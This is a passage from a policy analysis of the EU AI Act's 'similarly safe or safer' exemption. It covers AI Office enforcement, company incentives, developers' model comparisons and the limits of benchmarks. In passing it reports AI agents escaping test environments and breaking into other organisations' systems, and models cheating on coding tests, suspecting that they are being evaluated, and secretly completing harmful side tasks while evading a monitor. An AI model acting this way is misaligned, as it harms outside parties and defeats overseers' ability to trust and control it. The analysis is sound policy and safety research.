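A company may publish no summary, in which case the public can't tell whether it claimed similarity or decided for another reason that publication wasn't necessary. Researchers can't dispute a comparison if they don't know which model was the reference.

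A mistake could also come out in other ways. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on others' models. An employee who knows that a company left out an unfavourable benchmark could use the whistleblower tool. A company building on the model might notice that the model can do something its predecessor couldn't. The model's provider also has to analyse and report the root cause of any serious incident, which would prompt questions, but only after the harm has happened.

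### The AI Office's powers and staff

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the AI Office gained in August 2026. The Office can demand documents and information. If these aren't sufficient, or if the independent experts on the AI Act's Scientific Panel issue a formal alert, it can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a company to comply, add safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

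These powers are well suited to checking a disputed claim of similarity. The AI Office could ask for both models' answers to each question and check whether the company calculated the error correctly. It could then run a longer benchmark on both models, or appoint experts to do the testing that the company skipped.

A fine is less certain because the European Commission has said that the Code imposes no obligations of its own, so any fine would have to rest on the AI Act. A company that wrongly claimed similarity could admit that it had departed from the Code but argue that its own testing still satisfied Article 55. However, the Commission focuses on adherence to the Code when it supervises signatories, and a company that had relied on an exemption it didn't qualify for would be in a poor position. Christoph adds that companies can be fined for giving misleading information in response to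 a formal request.

The European Commission would probably start with a technical dialogue with the company. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where they aren't enough. The page doesn't mention similar models. The dialogues are private, so the AI Office may have given individual companies advice on the provision that others haven't seen.

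Staffing is the main limit on how many claims the AI Office can check. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in a reply to a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In a July 2025 statement, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Christoph also considers the office under-resourced and cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

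Suppose 10 companies each release six models a year and claim similarity on all four named risks for every model. The AI Office would receive 240 claims a year, or about six for each of the 40 people in its safety unit. They could read that many, although they have plenty of other work. They couldn't rerun the benchmarks for all of them, let alone repeat a month of skipped testing, so the office would have to pick a small number to examine closely.

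### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's first formal requests covered subjects close to the exemptions. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August 2026 (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission was asking developers of the most advanced models how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they used outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It didn't ask every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright in the same period.

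A company that had not used outside evaluators because its model was "similarly safe or safer" would have to explain this in its answer. The requests could therefore reveal doubtful claims even if the AI Office wasn't looking for them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an October speech in which Virkkunen again listed external evaluation among the subjects.

The best-known cases concern security incidents, not the "similarly safe or safer" status. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the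 Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents because of its research exemption.

That dispute shouldn't affect a wrong claim of similarity, because such a claim concerns a model that the company has put on the market. The cases do suggest that the AI Office reads what companies send, since it asked for more when it found voluntary documents inadequate. But it acted after the companies had disclosed serious incidents, and a small, unnoticed gain in a model's knowledge of biology wouldn't lead to such a disclosure.

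### The incentive to claim similarity

A company saves something for certain when it claims similarity, and pays only if the claim is wrong and somebody finds out. It doesn't have to look for outside evaluators, give them access or wait for their results. It also avoids the risk that they publish something embarrassing. If the company cares only about money, the claim is worth making when:

savings > chance the claim is wrong × chance of discovery × cost of discovery

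Suppose the exemptions save a company €5 million, there is a 20% chance that the claim is wrong, and discovery of the error would cost €500 million in fines and lost business. On average, the company gains from making the claim if an error has less than a 5% chance of being discovered. If discovery would cost only €50 million, perhaps because the AI Office accepted the mistake as honest, that threshold rises to 50%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the incentive to make the claim depends on whether the AI Office would punish a mistake or only ask the company to correct it.

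The formula also suggests that carelessness is a bigger danger than lying. With a 1% chance of discovery and a cost of €500 million, the expected penalty is €1 million. A company with no other reason to run extra tests would therefore spend at most €1 million on them to check its claim. Appendix 2.2 makes this worse because only known differences in safeguards and propensities count against the new model.

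The exemptions also make a false claim less likely to be discovered. Outside evaluators are among the people most likely to notice that a new model is more dangerous, but they lose their role as soon as the company claims that it isn't. In most areas of regulation, the usual inspectors stay in place even when a company makes a doubtful claim.

Discovery could cost Alphabet up to €9 billion, and even a 1% chance of losing that much would be worth taking seriously. Companies have reasons to expect a smaller penalty, though. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, and later against other platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A company that had documented its reasoning and made an honest mistake could reasonably expect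 the Commission to talk to it before imposing a fine.

The company must justify its claim in writing to the AI Office and keep its evaluation records for at least a decade. If a later incident showed that the model was much more dangerous than its reference model, investigators could check which tests the company had run and what it knew. This makes a dishonest claim risky for years and gives the company a good reason not to hide a bad result. It gives the company much less reason to look for one, since a company that runs few tests will have few warning signs in its records.

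The savings may also be small. If Measure 3.2 still requires the company to test the model itself, which is the better reading, the company saves some time and the cost of outside evaluators, but not the whole assessment. It also has to write a separate justification for each risk, which takes specialists' time. A company that already works with outside evaluators might prefer to keep them and avoid the argument. This reply is fairly strong for a company that releases one flagship model a year, but weaker for one that releases a model every month, because it pays for outside testing each time and even a short delay matters.

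Companies also have their own reasons to avoid releasing a dangerous model. A catastrophe would probably destroy a company's reputation, and many of its safety staff care about preventing one. But other people would bear most of the harm, and the company would rarely suffer for a slight increase in risk.

The AI Office could change the incentive without checking every claim. If it examined one claim in 10 at random and repeated enough of the testing to find half of the mistakes, the chance of discovery would be at least 5%, just enough to make the first invented claim no longer worthwhile. It would have to examine 24 of the earlier calculation's 240 claims each year, which is more realistic for a unit of about 40 people. The checks would work best if companies knew about them in advance, because that would give them a reason to test more carefully before making a claim.

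## How developers have compared new models with earlier ones

No developer appears to have publicly claimed the "similarly safe or safer" status for a named model. This is weak evidence about how often developers use the status, because they justify it to the AI Office in a confidential report, and those that qualify may not have to publish a summary. Developers also have their own rules for deciding when a new model is too similar to an earlier one to need full testing, and they have published several comparisons made under those rules.

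### The EU status in company policies

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of the policy it keeps under the Code, refers to the "similarly safe or safer" status by name (OpenAI, 28 May 2026). Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2.2.

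This mostly follows Measure 7.6, but OpenAI leaves out the requirement that the model qualify for every identified risk. It may have done so only to keep a summary brief. But if OpenAI applied its version as written, it could skip the update for a model that was similar to its reference on biological risk but more dangerous on cyber offence.

OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" ask outside experts for input, and it doesn't list "similarly safe or safer" status as a reason to skip outside evaluators. Under the Code, however, OpenAI could release a model without outside testing only if the model had that status or if OpenAI had searched for evaluators and failed to find any.

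The framework also allows "lighter-touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model, to help it decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. Before a release, OpenAI compares the model's scores with thresholds it chose in advance to indicate a new risk tier. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A comparison under Appendix 2.2 would therefore compare two lower bounds, so the real gap between the models could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

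xAI (2026) relies mainly on the calendar. Its policy of 30 June commits it to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and it may run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. xAI uses the Code's names for the four main risks, but its rules on assessment contain no test of similarity. Grok 4 Fast came out two months after Grok 4, and under the current policy a model like that might get only a smaller evaluation. The Code requires a full assessment before each new model goes on the market, so a yearly assessment would be enough only for a company that released one model a year.

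Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and that a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers California's AI safety law and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic's published comparisons under the scaling policy are therefore evidence of how a developer reasons about similar models, but not of how Anthropic has applied Appendix 2.

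### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an update to Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May. Under Anthropic's scaling policy at the time, a model needed comprehensive safety testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model tested that way. A model met this standard if its scores on automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least four times as much "effective compute", or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated.

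Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computing. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company that uses three times as much compute, with methods that are three times as efficient, increases its effective compute ninefold. Converting test scores into this measure is difficult. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it couldn't make confident predictions with its 2024 techniques for an earlier version of the rule, which had a sixfold safety buffer. It used observations and rough predictions instead.

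Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) concludes that Opus 4.1 met neither criterion, but gives no estimate of the model's effective compute. Because the policy requires no further testing when neither criterion is met, the tests Anthropic ran were voluntary. It ran automated tests but left out those that needed human participants, including expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. It also gave low priority to saturated tests, and its government partners did no new testing before the release.

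| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Questions about DNA and protein sequences | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Questions about scientific figures | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hacking challenges solved | 16 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
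| Hard software problems solved (average) | 16.6 of 42 | 18.4 of 42 |
| Harmful requests handled safely | 97.3% | 98.8% |

Anthropic judged Opus 4.1's gains over Opus 4 to be incremental and kept the same level of safeguards. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that there has to be some threshold for a full round of testing, because otherwise even a trivial "4.0.1" would need one.

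Opus 4.1 would not have met the conditions of Appendix 2.2 so easily. Opus 4 was a plausible reference model, since it came out before the Code and Anthropic had tested it extensively. But Opus 4.1 scored higher on five of the seven biology tests in the table, so Anthropic would have needed the exception for minor increases. Gains of one or two points look minor, so a company could reasonably use the exception for biological risk. However, the tests weren't very precise, and on creative biology the error in each score was nine times the difference between the models.

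The evidence of similarity is weaker for cyber offence. Opus 4.1 solved two more hacking challenges, a gain of about 6 percentage points. If the two models disagreed on 12% of the challenges, as neighbouring entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified typically do, Opus 4.1 would have passed a non-inferiority test only if Anthropic had been willing to accept a gain of about 15 points. This estimate uses the earlier formula, which is only rough for such a small test. Showing similarity on this risk would have required many more challenges.

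Some scores fell by surprising amounts. On a test of training a model by reinforcement learning, the best score dropped from 0.625 to 0.425. On a test of making low-level code run faster, the best speed-up fell from 73 times to 58 times. An improved model is unlikely to have become that much worse at machine learning research, so the drops were probably mostly due to chance, and random variation that large could also have hidden a real gain.

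Anthropic also looked at propensities, which matter for the last condition of Appendix 2.2. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. However, Anthropic thought that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat on coding tasks, for example by writing code that only passes the tests it has been shown. The model also showed slightly more signs of suspecting that it was being tested, which Anthropic called concerning because such suspicion could make the results less valid. Neither change was large, but a company claiming similarity on loss of control would have to explain why they didn't matter.

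The addendum also corrected an error that could have distorted the comparison. Anthropic had originally reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when instructed not to. The correct figure was 19%, and Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%. With the old figure, Opus 4.1 would have looked more than three times as likely to cheat as Opus 4. An overstated old score could have hidden an increase, so a company should check the reference model's old scores before reusing them, or run the tests on both models again.

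### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some it uses only internally. Between these reports, it publishes a separate analysis of a newly released model if the model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic doesn't define this phrase numerically.

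The new rule governs when Anthropic publishes an analysis, rather than when it has to test, as the old rule did. Anthropic still publishes a system card when it launches a model. The policy doesn't specify how much testing is needed for a model that isn't "significantly more capable", so outsiders have to infer this from the system cards.

The comparison also no longer has to be with the model that the new one replaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, with gains in coding, computer use, mathematics and scientific reasoning. For the risk assessment, Anthropic instead compared it with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general access. Opus 5 was not more capable than Fable 5 overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. (Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer intends.)

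Under Appendix 2, a company could use the same approach to qualify a flagship upgrade if it already sells a stronger model. Opus 5 would probably fail a comparison with Opus 4.8 because of its gains in general capabilities. It would have a much better chance against Fable 5, if Fable 5 met the conditions for a safe reference model.

Anthropic has also used a fixed model as a baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The promise made extra analysis the default for more capable models, including Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had decided did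 not cross the threshold.

### Small models judged by larger ones

The simplest comparisons are between a small model and a larger one from the same family. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", and states that Flash is less capable than Pro. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines these levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes steps to reduce it.

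For content safety, which includes child safety, Google compared Gemini 3 Flash with an earlier small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found similar or better performance. Using two comparisons is sensible because the Pro model gives an upper limit for capabilities and the older Flash model shows whether behaviour has got worse. Appendix 2.2 is less flexible, since it requires the company to compare both capabilities and safeguards with the same reference model for each systemic risk.

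A safety argument based on a larger model can also go out of date. According to Google DeepMind's model cards, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) built on Gemini 3 Flash, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) built on 3.5, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) built on 3.6, with improvements to its core reasoning. After three rounds of improvement, Google can't assume that a Flash model is still weaker than Gemini 3 Pro. It would need to test this or use a newer Pro model as the reference. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the policy, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders.

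In its online summaries, Anthropic (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, with the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had not crossed the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for automated research. Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed them either. On an index that combines many tests, Sonnet scored 167.93 and Opus 169.12. The summary gives no margin of error for either figure, so readers can't tell whether the gap is meaningful.

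Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, though, which also limit biology research capabilities that people could use for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5 has only the safeguards that Anthropic used for the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic justified this by estimating that Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new chemical or biological weapons was similar to or below Opus 5's, and well below Opus 5.5's.

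Opus 5.5 would therefore be an awkward reference for biological risk under Appendix 2.2, because Sonnet 5.5 has weaker safeguards as well as weaker capabilities. Opus 5 would be a better choice because its safeguards match Sonnet 5.5's. But Anthropic would need to show that Sonnet 5.5 was no better than Opus 5 at helping people make known weapons too, and Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests of that ability.

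Anthropic also cut back its own testing for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Because the model wasn't at the frontier, Anthropic assessed its chemical and biological capabilities only with automated tests and omitted the usual ones involving human experts and participants. On four tests related to known weapons, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, but below Opus 5.

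Haiku still did better than the larger models on part of one test, where it predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave this result little weight because Haiku struggled with using its predictions to design new sequences and with longer research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, but under Appendix 2.2 a company in the same position would have to rely on the exception for minor increases.

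Anthropic noted that a less capable model can still behave in unintended ways, and tested whether Haiku 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched. On one test, when the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

### Upgrades that carried more risk

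Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, presents the model as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's frontier, because the Opus and Mythos models were more capable. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Under Appendix 2.2, a company could have had trouble using Sonnet 4.6 as the reference model for loss of control, but a stronger Opus model might have been a valid reference.

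Three months later, the rating for the next Sonnet model, Sonnet 5.5, rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had raised its general estimate of alignment risk in August 2026, after newly disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing made it less certain how its models would behave, and it then gave Sonnet 5.5 the higher rating too. A test result for Sonnet 5.5 also supported the change. Part of the increase therefore reflects what Anthropic had learned about its models in general, and may not mean that Sonnet 5.5 itself was more dangerous.

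In the test with the secret side task, Sonnet 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden, it succeeded more often than Sonnet 5 but less often than Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Questions about virology or general reasoning don't measure this ability, so a company that ran only those could have missed the difference.

Here too, the result depends on the reference model. The new model was better at avoiding detection than Sonnet 5 but worse than Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had used Sonnet 5 as the reference, it would have had to treat the increase as a known difference under the last condition. A company that chose Opus 5.5 could report a lower score and wouldn't have to mention the increase since Sonnet 5.

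If the incidents made Anthropic less certain about its models in general, they could weaken the case for the older models, including the reference model, as well as the new one. Two models can be equally risky even though both are riskier than the company thought. A company in this position should check whether its reference model still meets the conditions of Appendix 2.1 before relying on the comparison.

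### How the rules differ from Appendix 2

| Rule | How the company judges similarity | Baseline | What it can skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Test scores converted into effective compute, and accumulated improvements | Last comprehensively assessed model | Further testing under its policy |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether the model is "significantly more capable" | All models with a published analysis of the relevant risks | A separate risk analysis between regular reports |
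| OpenAI, May 2026 | No material change in capabilities, or the EU status | The model at its last update, or the EU reference model | The six-monthly report update |
| xAI, June 2026 | No test of similarity | None | A full assessment, for up to a year |
| Appendix 2 of the Code | Scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences, for each risk | A safe reference model | Outside testing and some reports |

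Anthropic's 2025 rule was the most precise because it set a numerical threshold of four times the predecessor's effective compute. This was generous, since a model with three times the effective compute could go without any further testing. Appendix 2.2 permits only "minor" increases in capability, which should rule out many models that Anthropic's old threshold would have exempted. However, Anthropic fixed its threshold in advance, and Appendix 2.2 doesn't require companies to do the same.

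A model's abilities can grow after release as people find better prompts and tools for it. The old rule also required a new assessment after six months' worth of such improvements, even if test scores had barely changed. Appendix 2 has no equivalent. The Code's six-monthly report updates could serve a similar purpose, but they don't apply to a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer on every risk.

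Anthropic's old rule for choosing a baseline was close to the stricter reading of Appendix 2, under which a model that skipped outside testing can't become the next reference model. Under that rule, the company counted small gains together until it did another comprehensive assessment. Its current rule is looser, because an analysis in a system card is enough to make a model part of the baseline, even without the most thorough testing.

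The biggest difference between these comparisons and the one in Appendix 2.2 is their purpose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview that lists twelve developers' policies, identifies capability thresholds as a shared component. Anthropic compared Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5 to determine whether Sonnet had crossed a higher threshold. That isn't enough to satisfy Appendix 2.2, so a company that copied this argument from its system card into its Model Report would still have to compare the models' risks below the threshold.

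## Capability gains that light benchmarks can miss

A new model can match its reference model on every light benchmark and still be more dangerous. Adding questions reduces the random error in a score, but it won't reveal a gain in an ability the benchmark doesn't measure. Appendix 2.2 offers some protection against this, though more against hidden abilities than against changes in how a model behaves.

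### Abilities that a quick test doesn't bring out

A light-weight benchmark usually gives a model one attempt at each question, often without tools. Someone who wants to misuse the model can give it a command line, let it work for hours, and retry whenever it fails. If testers understate the capabilities of the new model and the reference model by the same amount, the comparison is still accurate, but it becomes inaccurate if the new model benefits more from the added tools, time and retries.

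A benchmark that allows only one attempt per task can miss a gain that becomes clear over repeated attempts. Suppose the reference model solves a typical hacking task 3% of the time and the new model 6% of the time. On a set of 40 tasks with one attempt each, the models would solve about one and two tasks, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. With 12 independent attempts at each task, they would solve 31% and 52% of the tasks. OpenAI scores one set of hacking challenges this way, counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

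More computing time can also favour the newer model. For the same survey of hacking ability, Epoch AI collected results from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long chain of attack steps. It used only runs with a limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), except for GPT-4o, an older model whose performance had levelled off far below its limit of 10 million. A test with a small token limit would have measured GPT-4o fairly but could have stopped a newer model while it was still making progress.

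Gains from new tools are even harder to detect with written questions. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 could only give instructions for using biological design software. Two models could explain the software equally well even if only one could run it.

The benchmark condition in Appendix 2.2 should catch these gains because companies must run the benchmarks under the Code's full elicitation standard. Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) mentions adapting computing time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The company must also consider any products it knows of that already use similar models. If customers have built a coding agent around the reference model, the company should therefore test the new model inside that agent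 too, unless it can rule out a similar use.

This requirement is in tension with the word "light-weight", because fine-tuning two models and letting each work through 100 million tokens per task is neither quick nor cheap. A company can partly resolve this by automating the test, so that it uses a lot of computing but little staff time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' published practices with Appendix 3.2. These practices include flexible limits on text length in hacking tests and five attempts at a task in some chemical and biological tests, so methods like these were already in use when the Code was new.

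There is also some evidence that simple tests elicit more from a model than many users would. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience hard computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could consult several leading models, but the models often scored higher alone than the participants did with their help. On most of the task sets, the researchers had tested the models with a plain prompt and no worked examples. A simple test is therefore less likely to understate what a novice could get from a model than to understate what a skilled attacker could get.

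A model's capabilities may increase after release. METR (2026) points out that outsiders can take months to build tools and techniques that make a model more useful. A comparison at launch can't include tools that don't exist yet, so the company has to allow for them in its safety margin.

### One skill rising on its own

Developers often train a model heavily on one kind of task. If that task is writing software, the model might get much better at hacking while its scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely change. How often this happens depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated.

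Scores on different benchmarks have moved together quite closely over several years. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks were positively correlated.

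Dangerous abilities have broadly improved along with general ability. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%, and they overtook experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that is much weaker in general is therefore probably weaker at these tasks too.

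The correlations are less useful for two models that are nearly equal. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises them, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test. A standard statistical formula shows how much this can matter. If r is the correlation across all models, and the general ability of a narrower group varies only u times as much, the correlation within that group is about:

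r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.73 and u = 0.2, r′ is only 0.21, though the formula is for ordinary correlations and is approximate for rankings. So among models already close in general ability, a general score may be of very little help in judging which one is better at a particular skill. Appendix 2.2 is mostly about pairs of models that are close in this way.

The differences that remain may also matter for safety. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a statistical analysis by Epoch AI, found one large common factor and a much smaller second one that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second factor were good at working as agents but worse at vision and maths. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ in their ability to carry out a long task with tools, which would be more useful to an attacker than skill in geometry.

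These studies don't give a correlation for each of the Code's four main risks. Epoch AI's categories are maths, coding, reasoning and "other", and its general index of capabilities contains almost no hacking tests. Epoch AI had to add 34 cyber benchmarks to measure hacking separately (*Domain-specific ECI*). Biology scores have risen with general ability, but the evidence doesn't show how closely the two are correlated. Loss of control depends much on propensities, which barely correlate with general ability. Harmful manipulation has the least evidence of the four.

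Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 to help them secure their software, shows how quickly hacking ability can jump. On Epoch AI's cyber index, it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's general abilities may have jumped as well, so it isn't a clean example of one skill rising alone. But a company that had extrapolated from earlier models would have badly underestimated its hacking ability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute's estimates were also overtaken. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months,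 and both models were well above that trend too.

A model can improve much more at one hacking skill than at another, so a company that tests only one could miss a large gain in the other. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting known software weaknesses, but couldn't tell whether it was also much better at finding weaknesses on a fixed budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

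The timing of the test also matters. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and some people who thought the reaction to the model was exaggerated had relied on results from that version. The version partners received was much stronger. A company that ran its Appendix 2.2 comparison on an early version and then continued training could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the final model's safety.

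Appendix 2.2 deals with uneven gains by having companies judge each risk separately, using benchmarks relevant to that risk. If those benchmarks miss an improvement, the last condition may still apply, because the company knows what it trained the model to do. A company that has spent months training a model on security tasks has good reason to look for a gain in hacking ability, and shouldn't rule one out just because the model's score on a quick test is unchanged.

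### Written questions and practical tasks

Written biology questions were most useful when models did badly on them, because a model that can't answer basic questions about biology can't be much help in a laboratory. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"*, a comment on the March 2025 draft of the Code, calls this "proof by non-example". But a high score doesn't prove that a model would be much help, and once two models both beat human experts, equal scores don't show that they would be equally useful to an attacker.

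In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far strong benchmark results carry over to a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

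| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI got further on average. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

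Hong and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the benchmarks looked more alarming. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more practice might not have been enough.

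The results surprised specialists too. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. According to the trial paper, the forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks.

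In a study of computer-based tasks by Zhang and colleagues, novices using the same generation of models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. The study had only 57 participants, some of whom had experience testing language models. Together, the two studies suggest that written tests are a reasonable guide to planning and troubleshooting on paper, but a poor guide to whether someone can do the work by hand.

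Benchmarks may still be good for comparing models, because a test can exaggerate how useful two models are and still rank them correctly. The laboratory trial couldn't show whether benchmarks rank models correctly, or whether two models with equal scores help novices equally, because participants could choose freely among many models and new ones became available during the trial.

A trial comparing two similar models would have to be very large. If 6% of people succeeded with the reference model and 9% with the new one, a 50% increase, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. METR, which had a researcher on that trial's team, doesn't think companies can run a trial for every release. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still mean what people think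 they mean, and using the benchmarks in between. That seems sensible for Appendix 2.2 as well, except for models with downloadable weights, which a company can't withdraw if a later trial shows more risk than the benchmarks did.

### Where cheap tests predict expensive ones

Questions from ordinary benchmarks can predict performance on long computer tasks surprisingly well. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used 14 models' results on 19 ordinary benchmarks to predict their scores on four that are expensive to run, in which models had to fix software or research a question using tools. It selected individual questions whose results tracked a model's score on an expensive benchmark, and used a regression to turn the answers into a predicted score. To test the method, it repeatedly left one model out, fitted the regression to the others, and predicted the missing model's score.

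With about 100 questions, the predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. It cost less than 1% as much as the full tests. By the paper's estimates, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while most of the ordinary questions cost less than a cent each.

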